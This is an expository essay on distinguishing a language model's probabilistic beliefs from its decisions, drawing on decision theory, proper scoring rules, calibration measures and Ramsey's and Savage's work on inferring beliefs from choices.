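# Measuring an AI system's beliefs and its decisions separately

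## Beliefs, decisions and how each can go wrong

Acting under uncertainty requires judging how likely the possible outcomes are and choosing an action. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, separates these two steps. The judgement is a belief, expressed as a probability. The choice depends on that belief and on how good or bad each outcome would be. For example, a doctor who thinks a patient has a 20% chance of an infection may reasonably order a cheap test but decide against a dangerous operation.

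The distinction between beliefs and decisions now matters in practice for large language models ("models" from here on), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because people ask them to make forecasts, place bets and carry out tasks as agents. A model that does badly at these may have misjudged the odds, or it may have judged them well but decided badly. Fixing one fault may not fix the other, and researchers disagree about how to tell them apart.

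### A hail warning

*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on the task of a Denver forecaster who must decide whether to warn the public of hail. The cases came from HailFinder, a statistical network of 56 weather variables that experts designed in the 1990s. A model read a short description of seven atmospheric conditions, estimated the probability of significant or severe hail, and decided whether to issue a warning given stated costs. HailFinder yields an exact probability for every such description, so the researchers could compare the model's estimate with a reference probability, the one that the evidence supports.

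A loss function is a table that gives the loss for each action in each state of the world. Suppose that a false alarm (a warning and no hail) has a loss of 2, a miss (hail and no warning) has a loss of 8, a correct decision has a loss of 0, and today's reference probability of hail is 30%. The expected loss of an action is its average loss, weighted by the probabilities. Warning has an expected loss of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, and silence has an expected loss of 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. The forecaster should therefore warn, even though hail will probably not come.

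The general rule takes one line of algebra. Write p for the probability of hail. Warning is better than silence when

(1 − p) × cost of false alarm < p × cost of miss,

which rearranges to

p > cost of false alarm / (cost of false alarm + cost of miss).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. Here it is 2 / (2 + 8) = 0.2. Swap the two costs and it becomes 0.8, so that the same 30% now calls for silence. Sun and colleagues used nine pairs of costs, each adding up to 10, which gives thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. (Weather economists often write the threshold as a cost-loss ratio C/L, where C is the price of precautions and L the damage they prevent. It is the same formula: a false alarm wastes C, and a miss costs L − C more than precautions would have.)

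A forecaster can estimate the probability correctly or incorrectly, and then choose well or badly given that estimate. The table shows the four combinations, with 10% as the mistaken estimate. Its last column gives the regret, which is the expected loss of the action taken minus that of the best available action, both calculated at the reference probability of 30%.

| Stated probability | Action | Sensible, given the stated probability? | Expected loss | Regret |
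|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | warns | yes | 1.4 | 0 |
| 30% | stays silent | no | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 10% | stays silent | yes | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 10% | warns | no | 1.4 | 0 |

The two forecasters who stayed silent acted the same way, although one misjudged the weather and the other judged it correctly but weighed the consequences badly. The two who warned look equally good, though one of them made two mistakes that cancelled out. A wrong probability can also be harmless on its own. If the true probability is 30%, a forecaster who says 60% is further off than one who says 10%, but still correctly warns because 30% and 60% are both above the threshold for warning.

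Real models can make a bad choice despite having a correct belief. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model navigate a small maze written as text. In three failures they describe, the model chose a direction blocked by a wall, but correctly reported that the wall was there when asked separately.

Luck can make the better policy look worse, because it does worse on most days. When the chance of hail is 30%, no hail falls on seven days in ten, and on those days a forecaster who warns loses 2 while one who stays silent loses nothing. Warning is still better in the long run because a miss brings a much larger loss, but the advantage can take many days to show. After ten days with a 30% chance of hail, assuming the days are independent, the forecaster who never warns is still ahead or level about 38% of the time. It takes 84 days for the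 expected gap in average loss to reach twice its standard error. Stephenson (2025) derives general formulas for the expected value and variance of the total loss from repeated warnings of this kind.

### Scoring probabilities

A probability forecast states the chance of an event as a number between 0 and 1. A single forecast is hard to check, since a 30% chance of hail is compatible with both hail and no hail, so meteorologists check forecasts in sets. Much of the vocabulary comes from them, and a guide by the World Meteorological Organization's WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research explains it. Calibration, which the guide calls reliability, is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a forecaster is well calibrated, events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Discrimination is how well the probabilities separate cases where the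 event happens from cases where it does not.

Calibration and discrimination can each exist without the other. A forecaster who gives the long-run average frequency of hail every day is calibrated but doesn't distinguish days with hail from days without it. One who says 55% before every day with hail and 45% before every other day discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated. Studies of models often summarise calibration as expected calibration error, which is computed by sorting forecasts into bins and averaging the gaps between each bin's average stated probability and its observed frequency. The common measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly picked event received a higher probability than a randomly picked non-event. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

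The Brier score depends on both properties. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over the forecasts, and lower is better. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a score that would not lead forecasters to say something other than what they thought. Brier complained that many schemes made it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to predict the weather.

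Brier's original version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives double the score of the modern yes/no form. In the paper's example, it rained on three occasions out of ten, and the forecasts scored 0.19. A forecaster who couldn't tell one occasion from another could have scored 0.42 at best, by saying 30% every time.

The score removes the temptation because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning one whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports what it believes. The proof is short. Let q be the forecaster's belief and r the number it reports. The event happens with probability q, for a score of (1 − r)², and otherwise the score is r². The expected score is

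q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r²

= r² − 2qr + q

= (r − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared term is smallest, at zero, when r = q, so an honest report has the lowest expected score. With a belief of 30%, the expected score is 0.21 for an honest report, 0.25 for a report of 50% and 0.30 for a report of zero. Absolute error lacks this property. With the same belief, the expected error is 0.42 for an honest report and only 0.30 for a report of zero, so the forecaster does best by reporting no chance of hail.

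### Success rates and profits

The percentage of correct calls is a simpler measure, but it was already misleading people in the 1880s. In 1884, J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published results for 2,803 tornado forecasts, each in effect a yes or no. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts that 96.6% of them were right. Two months after Finley published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time, which takes no study of the weather, would have been right 98.2% of the time.

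Whether that makes Finley a bad forecaster depends on the costs of errors, which the percentage leaves out. Tornadoes followed 28 of his 100 "tornado" calls (28%) and 23 of his 2,703 "no tornado" calls (under 1%). With the costs from the hail example, 2 for a false alarm and 8 for a miss, he was right to warn at 28% and right not to warn below 1%. His errors add up to 328, against 408 for always saying "no". If both costs are 5, his knowledge of tornadoes is unchanged, but the threshold for warning rises from 0.2 to 0.5. Warning at 28% is then a mistake, and always saying "no" has the lower total, 255 against 475.

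Profit also depends on how much a bettor stakes. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked models to bet against market odds and included a worked example in the instructions. The market puts an event at 45.4%, the bettor puts it at 55.4%, and a bettor who wants to maximise the logarithm of wealth should stake $18.30 out of $100. A second bettor with the same estimate might stake all $100. Their profits will be very different, although neither knows more than the other. If the estimate is right, the second bettor will lose everything about 45% of the time.

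An agent's preferences also affect its decisions. Okcu and colleagues list three explanations for a model's bad action: it has a wrong picture of the situation, its preferences favour the wrong result, or it fails to turn its picture and preferences into a fitting action. The forecaster who says 30% and stays silent may have got the arithmetic wrong, or may dislike false alarms more than the official costs warrant. In the second case, staying silent was a competent choice given a different goal.

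### Getting a probability out of a model

People have always worried that human forecasters publish numbers that differ from what they really think. The WMO guide describes a 1993 essay in which Allan Murphy distinguished three ways a forecast can be good: it can match the forecaster's own best judgement, match what happened, or help somebody decide. Brooks and Doswell (1996) acknowledged that, in their own verification study, they could not tell whether the forecasts matched the forecaster's judgement. The same worry applies to models, and there are several ways to obtain a model's number.

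The obvious way to measure a model's beliefs is to ask the model. Sun and colleagues had models end their answers with a line such as "Probability: 0.37". Other researchers ask how confident a model is in an answer it has already given. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) does this with a prompt for a score from 0 to 100.

Researchers can also read the probability of the answer tokens. Before writing each token (a word or part of a word), a model computes a probability for every possible token. Pal and colleagues asked for a single letter, T for true or F for false, and divided the probability of T by the combined probability of T and F. If T has a probability of 0.54 and F has 0.06, the result is 0.9. The method needs access to these probabilities, which not every provider gives.

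Sampling requires only time and money. Pal and colleagues asked a model the same question 100 times with the randomness of its output turned up. They measured its confidence as the share of answers that matched the one it gave with the randomness off. This measures how consistent the answers are, so a model that makes the same mistake every time gets 100%. For outside events, the share can be a poor guide to the probability the model assigns. A model that puts the chance of hail at 30% but always replies with the likelier outcome would say "no hail" all 100 times.

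Pal and colleagues tested models ranging from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The average calibration error was 0.428 for token probabilities, 0.127 for stated numbers and 0.117 for sampling. These averages cover different mixes of models and tasks, so the small gap between the last two means little. Training on human feedback, which adjusts a model towards answers that people prefer, may partly explain the high error for token probabilities. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), such training can worsen the calibration of token probabilities, and asking the model to state a number can then work better, though prompting alone does not reliably correct overconfidence.

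In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026), a second pass read a model's finished reasoning and gave a confidence score. Changing the wording of the instructions for that pass changed the quality of the scores, even though the reasoning was identical. Other possible measures include hedging words such as "probably", which *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) includes among its signals, and probes, small classifiers that Okcu and colleagues trained to estimate from a model's internal activity what it represents about its surroundings. Researchers have not settled on a best method, and no method guarantees that its number is the one the model acts on.

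### Four views on what to measure

One view is that researchers should score only the probabilities, using a proper scoring rule, because good probabilities serve any decision-maker, whatever losses they face. A rival view is that researchers should infer beliefs from choices by varying the losses, finding the threshold at which the model switches from warning to silence, and treating that threshold as its probability. Sun and colleagues collect both a reported probability and an action, and split the regret between them. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) propose testing whether the reported probabilities explain the model's decisions before applying any of these methods.

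The main disagreement is about whether a reported probability is the model's true belief. Sun and colleagues use it as an observable proxy without assuming that it is. Yamin and colleagues test that assumption, and they treat it separately from accuracy because a decision-maker can sincerely hold a wrong belief. The views also differ on whether to judge a choice by the preferences in the prompt or by the model's own, and on how much depends on having a reference probability, which is available for a hail network but not for an election.

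The methods can give very different results for the same case, such as the forecaster who said 10% and then warned. Scoring the probability shows a plain error. Inferring the belief from the choice gives a probability above 20%. The split shows a loss from the belief and an equal gain from acting against it. In a test of whether the stated number guides action, the case would be evidence that it does not.

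## The case for scoring probabilities alone

One forecast can serve many people. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2023) gives the example of a city that might cancel its New Year's Eve fireworks if the chance of a thunderstorm exceeds 60%. An airport might move its ground crew indoors at 10%. The forecaster doesn't know their thresholds or how much each would lose from a wrong decision, and doesn't need to. On this view, the forecaster's job is to give an accurate probability, and each user can apply their own threshold to it.

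Supporters of scoring probabilities alone can make the stronger claim that a proper score already measures how well people would decide if they followed the forecasts. This claim took about forty years to establish. Brier began his 1950 paper by complaining that the forecasts with the best scores may not be the most useful. His method gives honest reports the best score, but that doesn't show that a better score means better decisions.

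The statistician I. J. Good also wanted to encourage accurate probabilities. In a 1951 lecture, published in 1952 and reprinted in *Rational Decisions* (Good, 1992), he suggested what statisticians now call the logarithmic score and noted its connection with information theory. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. If hail falls, a forecaster who said 30% gets a penalty of 1.2 (using natural logarithms), one who said 1% gets 4.6, and one who said zero gets an infinite penalty.

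The Brier and logarithmic scores look unrelated, but in 1971 Leonard Savage showed that all proper scores have the same form. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, write it as

S(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x),

where x is the stated probability, y is the outcome (1 or 0) and φ is a convex curve, meaning one that bends upwards like a bowl. The penalty is the vertical gap, measured at the outcome, between the curve and the line that touches it at x. With φ(t) = t² the formula simplifies to (y − x)², the Brier score. A different bowl gives the logarithmic score.

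Mark Schervish proved in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989) that, leaving aside some technical exceptions, every proper scoring rule is a weighted average of the losses from yes/no decisions with different thresholds. The weight on each threshold is how sharply Savage's bowl-shaped curve bends at that point. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the idea to work by Shuford and colleagues in 1966, which Schervish generalised.

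### From an umbrella to the Brier score

*A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) builds up the theorem from a choice about whether to carry an umbrella. If it rains, Alice loses 1 with an umbrella and 4 without one. If it stays dry, she loses 2 with an umbrella and nothing without one. She loses at least 1 in the rain whatever she does, so that 1 doesn't affect her choice and Levinstein subtracts it. This leaves a loss of 3 for a miss (rain and no umbrella) and 2 for a false alarm (an umbrella and no rain). Dividing both by their total of 5 gives 0.6 and 0.4, so Alice should take the umbrella if her probability of rain is above 0.4.

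The same steps turn other yes/no decisions about an event into a loss of c for a false alarm and 1 − c for a miss. These add up to 1, so the decision threshold is c. Levinstein divides the original losses by their total, which is 5 in Alice's case and measures the stakes.

Now suppose that Alice has settled on a probability p but doesn't know which decision she will face. She will act if p is above the threshold c, and otherwise she won't. If the event fails to happen, she loses c at every threshold below p, because there she acted for nothing. If it happens, she loses 1 − c at every threshold above p, because there she failed to act. Adding up twice the loss over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

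event fails: ∫₀ᵖ 2c dc = p²

event happens: ∫ₚ¹ 2(1 − c) dc = (1 − p)²

which is the Brier score. The 2 only sets the scale. If thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a Brier score of 0.20 means an average loss of 0.10 per decision, in units where the two costs add up to 1. The nine evenly spaced thresholds in the hail test give a coarse version of the same average.

Levinstein also describes a bet for which the Brier score is exactly right. A ticket pays $2 if the event happens, and a bookmaker sets its price at random between $0 and $2. A bettor with probability p buys whenever the price is below 2p dollars. If the event fails, the bettor has lost p² dollars on average. If it happens, the bettor has missed out on an average of (1 − p)² dollars by refusing tickets that would have paid off. The Brier score is then an amount of money. (In prediction markets the bettor also chooses how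 much to stake, and Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, prove a related theorem for that case.)

The link between scores and decisions also holds for more than two actions. In any decision problem with payoffs between 0 and 1, the payoff from choosing the best action according to a forecast is a proper score for that forecast, because nobody can expect to gain by acting on a probability they don't believe. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) also states the converse, that every proper score between 0 and 1 is the payoff from some decision problem.

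A strong argument for scoring only the probabilities is that a Brier score covers every decision threshold at once, so the evaluator doesn't have to guess what the users of the forecast will want. Scoring a model's choices under one pair of penalties for the two kinds of error shows only how well it chooses under that pair.

### A better score and a worse decision

A lower average loss can still go with a higher loss at a particular threshold. Suppose the reference probability of hail is 30%. Forecaster A says 45% and forecaster B says 10%. The expected Brier score is 0.2325 for A and 0.25 for B, so A has the better score. (Saying 30% would have an expected score of 0.21.)

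At a threshold of 0.4, a false alarm has a loss of 0.4 and a miss a loss of 0.6. Warning has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, and silence has an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. A warns and has a regret of 0.10, while B correctly stays silent. At a threshold of 0.2, the losses are 0.2 and 0.8, so warning has an expected loss of 0.14 and silence 0.24. A correctly warns, while B stays silent and has a regret of 0.10.

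| Threshold | Best action | A (says 45%) | B (says 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | warn | warns, regret 0 | warns, regret 0 |
| 0.15 | warn | warns, regret 0 | silent, regret 0.15 |
| 0.20 | warn | warns, regret 0 | silent, regret 0.10 |
| 0.25 | warn | warns, regret 0 | silent, regret 0.05 |
| 0.35 | stay silent | warns, regret 0.05 | silent, regret 0 |
| 0.40 | stay silent | warns, regret 0.10 | silent, regret 0 |
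| 0.50 | stay silent | silent, regret 0 | silent, regret 0 |

A mistaken probability does harm only when the threshold lies between it and the reference probability. The regret is then the distance from the threshold to the reference probability. If we plot each forecaster's regret against the threshold, we get a triangle. A's regret rises from 0 at a threshold of 0.30 to 0.15 at 0.45, and B's falls from 0.20 at a threshold of 0.10 to 0 at 0.30. Doubling the areas of these triangles gives 0.0225 for A and 0.04 for B, which are the amounts by which their expected Brier scores exceed 0.21.

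The Brier score correctly indicates that B would do more harm across users with evenly spread thresholds, but it is a poor guide for someone whose threshold is always 0.4.

### Choosing the thresholds

An obvious reply is to change the weights. If most users of a forecast have thresholds between 0.3 and 0.45, the evaluator can put most of the weight there. The resulting score is still proper, and it ranks B above A. Levinstein calculates the weight on a threshold by multiplying the chance of facing a decision with that threshold by the expected stakes of that decision.

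The standard scores already contain such weights. The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight. The logarithmic score uses a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)), which is 4 at a threshold of 0.5 and about 101 at a threshold of 0.01. Levinstein thinks something like the logarithmic score suits the chance of a house fire, since a 1% chance justifies a much more expensive insurance policy than a 0.01% chance does. The fit isn't perfect, because at some point the chance is too small for anyone to act on. For rain, he prefers the spherical score, a less common rule that puts more weight near 0.5, where he expects the thresholds for most decisions about umbrellas and picnics to lie.

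*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) checks the logarithmic version numerically. It compares rules for combining several probabilities into one, using bets against an ideal "oracle". In one simulated setting, a plain average of the probabilities fell short of the oracle by 0.0891 bits per round. Summing the extra decision loss at every threshold, using the logarithmic weights, gave the same figure to four decimal places.

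The choice of weights can change which forecaster scores better. Dimitriadis and colleagues compare four sets of forecasts of solar flares from 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193. On the logarithmic score Dublin got 0.587, while the Korean score was infinite, because giving zero probability to even one event that then happens makes the whole average infinite. The economist Reinhard Selten objected to the logarithmic score for this reason. He did not accept that it should be "an unforgivable sin" to describe an extremely improbable event as impossible.

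Other familiar measures have weights too. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) recounts David Hand's finding that the area under the ROC curve of a calibrated classifier amounts to an average of losses over different costs. The paper calls the distribution of costs in that average undesirable.

Reweighting loses some of the appeal of a single score, because someone now has to know roughly what the users' costs are. A Murphy diagram avoids this by plotting a forecaster's average loss at every threshold, usually doubled so that the area under the curve equals the Brier score. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) named the diagram after Allan Murphy, who drew similar ones in the 1970s. If one forecaster's curve is below another's at every threshold, that forecaster does better on every proper score and is the better source for anyone who follows the forecasts. Among the solar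 flare forecasts, those of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration beat the Korean ones in this way. If the curves cross, as those for A and B do at 0.3, some two proper scores rank the forecasters in opposite orders.

Curves also cross in practice. Loveday and colleagues, of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, examined thunderstorm forecasts for the tropical waters north of the country in the summer of 2022–2023. The Bureau's meteorologists start from an automated forecast and edit it by hand. For one-day-ahead forecasts, the edited version did as well or better at most thresholds, but it was worse for users with thresholds between 22% and 29%. Loveday and colleagues attribute the worse results to an internal rule. Where the Bureau's separate outlook called thunderstorms "possible", a category that ends just below 30%, the meteorologists routinely cut higher probabilities to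 fit. This helped users with thresholds of 30% or more and hurt those with slightly lower ones. An overall score would have hidden the problem, and the diagram shows which users it affects.

A simulation in the same paper shows how measures without a basis in decisions can go wrong. One forecaster gave the true probabilities, another gave half of each, and a third gave double. Their Brier scores were 0.100, 0.106 and 0.125. Yet all three had the same maximum "critical success index", a measure popular among weather researchers that divides hits by the total number of hits, misses and false alarms. The maximum is calculated using the best threshold for each forecaster, chosen after the fact. This corrects for the doubling or halving, but a user who takes the forecasts at face value doesn't get that correction.

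### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination, and in 1973 Murphy split it into parts that separate the two. Sort the forecasts into groups that received the same stated probability. Write p for a group's stated probability, f for the frequency of the event in that group, and b for its frequency over all days. Then

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

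Reliability is the average of (p − f)², weighted by group size, and despite the name, lower is better. Resolution is the average of (f − b)², and higher is better. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), which depends only on the weather.

Suppose that hail falls on 30 days out of 100. The first forecaster in the table below says 30% every day. The second says 60% on 40 days, 24 of which have hail, and 10% on the other 60, 6 of which have hail. The third picks out the same 40 days but is overconfident, saying 90% on those days and 5% on the rest. Uncertainty is 0.21 for all three. The last two columns give the total loss over the 100 days for a user who follows the forecasts. In the first of these columns, each false alarm adds a loss of 2 and each miss adds 8. In the second, a false alarm adds 7 and a miss adds 3.

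| Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Loss at threshold 0.2 | Loss at threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% every day | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 140 | 90 |
| 60% or 10% | 0 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 80 | 90 |
| 90% or 5% | 0.0375 | 0.06 | 0.1875 | 80 | 130 |

The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated but useless, at least to anyone who already knows how often it hails. The user warns every day at the lower threshold and never at the higher one, and could have done so without the forecasts. Brier wrote in 1950 that a good match between stated and observed frequencies doesn't show how useful forecasts are. He thought the most useful ones generally lie near 0 or 1.

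The overconfident forecaster knows as much as the second one, but at a threshold of 0.7 a user would be better off with the forecaster who knows nothing. Miscalibration of this kind is easy to correct with enough past forecasts, because a user who notices that "90%" has meant 60% can relabel it. Missing resolution is much harder to fix, because a user can't learn which days are dangerous by relabelling a constant forecast. In the Australian study, the meteorologists' edits improved the Brier score mainly by improving calibration, while a new version of the Bureau's statistical system improved both calibration and discrimination.

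The split depends on how an evaluator groups the forecasts. Few forecasts share the same number when a forecaster can say 31% or 32%, so evaluators usually sort them into bins. Small changes to the bins can greatly change a plot of calibration. Dimitriadis and colleagues instead determine the groups from the data by fitting a rising line to the outcomes. Their method gives the same kind of split, into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty, for any proper score.

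### What calibration guarantees

An overconfident forecast can be worse than none, but users can rely on a calibrated one when choosing how to act. On the days when a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of hail, hail falls 30% of the time. Over those days, warning has an average loss of 0.7 times the loss from a false alarm, and silence has an average loss of 0.3 times the loss from a miss. A user who treats the 30% as correct therefore picks the better action for that group of days. The same holds for every other stated probability and for any sizes of the two losses. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) states the general result that, whatever the loss function, no rule for turning calibrated forecasts into actions has a lower expected loss than treating them as correct.

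*On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) gives a short proof that acting on a calibrated forecast is optimal, but stresses that this holds on average across the predictions. The guarantee also covers only people who know nothing beyond the forecast, an objection that *Calibration is sometimes sufficient for trusting predictions* (2024), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, raises about human experts. Suppose the days forecast at 30% are an even mixture of days with a 10% chance and days with a 50% chance, and a meteorologist can tell them apart on the radar. With a warning threshold of 20%, she should warn only on the 50% days, but following the calibrated forecast would have her warn on all of them.

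Perfect calibration is also hard to achieve, particularly when there are many possible outcomes and each forecast must give a probability for every one. In *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021), Zhao and colleagues proposed a more modest target, decision calibration, which requires forecasts that are safe to act on for anyone choosing among a limited number of actions. A doctor, for example, may have hundreds of possible diagnoses to consider but only a few treatments to choose from. The data and computing time needed to learn such forecasts depend on the number of actions, not on how many different forecasts the predictor can make. Zhao and colleagues argue that decision calibration is as good as perfect calibration for people choosing among no more than that number of actions.

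The harm from miscalibrated forecasts depends on how they are used, and two more recent measures take the worst case over all users with bounded payoffs. U-calibration, which Robert Kleinberg and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares a user who follows the forecasts with one who always takes the single action that is best in hindsight. Calibration decision loss, which Hu and Wu introduced in *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024), uses a tougher comparison. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) similarly defines it as the most that any user could gain by relabelling the forecasts before acting on them.

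An example based on one of Hu and Wu's shows the difference. A forecaster says 40% on days when the true chance of rain is 20%, and 60% on days when it is 80%. If both kinds of day are equally common, a user with a threshold of 0.3 always takes precautions, because both forecasts are above it. That is also the best single action, since it rains on half of all days, so the user has no regret by the standard of U-calibration. But if 40% were relabelled as 20%, the user would skip precautions on the drier days, lowering the expected loss on each of them from 0.24 to 0.14.

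These measures address the concern that a small average loss on the Brier score can hide a large loss for one unlucky user. They can't replace the Brier score, though, because the forecaster who says 30% every day has a calibration decision loss of zero. An evaluator who wants to know whether the forecasts are useful still needs to measure resolution or use a proper score that includes it.

### Acting on the stated number

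All of these results assume that the person acting uses the stated probability optimally. The derivation of the Brier score makes this assumption when it has Alice act whenever p is above c. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* states it when describing Schervish's theorem, which holds "assuming that thresholds are set optimally". Reweighting the thresholds does not remove the assumption, and neither does drawing a Murphy diagram, because every point on the curve is the loss of someone who follows the forecast.

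Levinstein states the argument's other assumptions. Alice has a single probability for each event and maximises expected utility, so she has no reason to report a different number, as a risk-averse forecaster might. Her actions also have no effect on whether the event happens. This last assumption is reasonable when she is deciding whether to take an umbrella in case it rains, but less so for an agent that negotiates or writes code, because its chance of success depends on what it does next.

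The assumption may be close to true when a person or a well-built program reads a model's forecast and applies the right threshold. It is much less safe when the model itself makes the decision. A model could correctly report a 30% chance of hail but warn only above 50%, whatever the costs. Its expected Brier score would be 0.21, the best possible. But it would stay silent at every threshold, as would a forecaster who decided sensibly but thought hail was impossible. That forecaster's expected Brier score would be 0.30. The gap of 0.09 is more than twice the penalty for B's mistaken 10%, and no score of the probabilities alone can detect it. Sun and colleagues found similar faults in real models, which could often estimate probabilities reasonably well but still fail to account for the costs when making decisions.

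## The case for reading beliefs from choices

If a model gives a 30% chance of hail but never issues a warning, no matter how much damage unexpected hail would do, its forecast and its behavior point to different beliefs. On the view that actions show what a model believes, the missing warning is the better evidence. Similarly, a person who says the ice is safe but refuses to step on it probably doesn't think it is safe.

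The view is especially persuasive for language models. A stated probability is text that a model can produce without risking anything. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* raises the possibility that this text is unconnected to anything else the model writes or does, and that training on people's preferences distorts the numbers a model states. Choices also matter most in the end, because an agent loses money or misses a diagnosis through what it does. Anyone who wants to predict an agent's actions has good reason to study its earlier ones.

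The argument is stronger when an agent places real orders or runs real commands than when the "action" in a test is only text, such as the word "warn". Writing that word has no more consequence for the model than writing a number.

### Ramsey's crossroads

The philosopher Frank Ramsey gave the classic statement of this view in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". He argued that the strength of a belief is the extent to which we are prepared to act on it. Strength of feeling would be a poor measure, because people feel almost nothing about the things they take most for granted.

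One of his examples is a traveller at a crossroads who thinks that one road is probably right and sets off along it. Somebody who knows the way is standing in a field some distance off, and the traveller can make a detour to ask. Write p for the traveller's belief that the road is right, r for the value of reaching the right place, w for the value of reaching the wrong one, and c for the cost of the detour. Carrying on is worth pr + (1 − p)w on average, and asking is worth r − c. The two are equal when

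c = (1 − p)(r − w), so that p = 1 − c / (r − w).

If the right place is worth 10 more than the wrong one, and the traveller would give up at most 3 to make a detour, the traveller's degree of belief is 0.7.

The same method works on a model that issues hail warnings. If the model warns at decision thresholds of 0.1 and 0.2 but not at 0.3 or above, its belief lies between 0.2 and 0.3. An experimenter who starts with the full range from 0 to 1 and halves it with each new pair of costs can narrow the belief to within one percentage point in seven choices.

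The calculation needs r, w and c, which are facts about what the traveller wants. Ramsey knew that choices between ordinary bets also depend on what the agent wants, because an extra pound means less to a rich person and some people simply like or dislike betting. He therefore began with an event that the agent doesn't care about for its own sake, such as the fall of a coin. One bet gives a good prize on heads and a bad one on tails, and another does the reverse. An agent who prefers the good prize but doesn't mind which bet it gets must think heads and tails equally likely.

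Bets on the coin then measure the agent's desires. Suppose the agent is indifferent between "A on heads, D on tails" and "B on heads, C on tails". Since heads and tails are equally likely, the step in value from B to A must be the same size as the step from D to C. Enough comparisons of this kind give a scale of utility, from which every other belief can be calculated. For example, an agent who is indifferent between a certain prize worth 6 and a bet worth 10 if it hails and nothing otherwise believes to degree 0.6 that it will hail.

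### Savage's theorem

Leonard Savage turned this approach into a theorem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He described an act by its consequence in each possible state of the world, and assumed that an agent can rank all acts. His main axioms are that

- the ranking is complete and has no cycles;
- if two acts have the same consequence in some states, those states don't affect which act the agent prefers (the "sure-thing principle");
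- which of two consequences is better doesn't depend on the state;
- which of two events the agent would rather bet on doesn't depend on the size of the prize.

Given these and some technical conditions, there is exactly one probability P, and one utility u apart from the choice of zero and unit, such that the agent prefers act f to act g whenever

Σ P(s) u(f(s)) > Σ P(s) u(g(s)),

where the sums run over the states s.

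The theorem shows only that the agent behaves as if it had this probability and this utility. It doesn't require the agent to calculate anything, which makes it attractive for systems that may contain nothing like a probability internally. Ramsey had moved in a similar direction in his 1929 postscript, *Probability and Partial Belief*, which replaces the psychological reading of his essay with a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

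People often violate the axioms. In an example Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests that they think black is less likely than red. Yet they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests the opposite, so no single probability for black fits both choices. A supporter of the choice method can count this in its favour, because someone with these preferences could still state a single figure for black if asked, which would hide the conflict.

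### One action, many explanations

The more serious difficulty arises even when the axioms hold. Suppose a model issues one hail warning. It may believe the probability of hail is 0.6 and treat a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which puts its threshold for warning at 0.5. Or it may believe the probability is 0.3 and treat a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the threshold at 0.2. An observer who sees only the warning can't tell which explanation is right.

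Varying the losses helps with some versions of the problem. Suppose a model with a belief of 0.3 has a fixed dislike of issuing warnings, equal to a loss of 1.5. With losses of 2 for a false alarm and 8 for a miss, warning reduces the expected loss by only 1.0, so the model stays silent and appears to have a belief below 0.2. If the experimenter multiplies both losses by ten, the reduction grows to 10, and the model warns.

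But suppose instead that a model weighs every miss k times as heavily as the instructions tell it to. It will warn when

p × k × cost of miss > (1 − p) × cost of false alarm.

A model with p = 0.6 and k = 1 warns whenever a false alarm costs less than 1.5 times as much as a miss. A model with p = 0.3 and k = 3.5 follows the same rule, because 0.3 × 3.5 / 0.7 is also 1.5. An experimenter who varies only the costs therefore cannot tell the two models apart.

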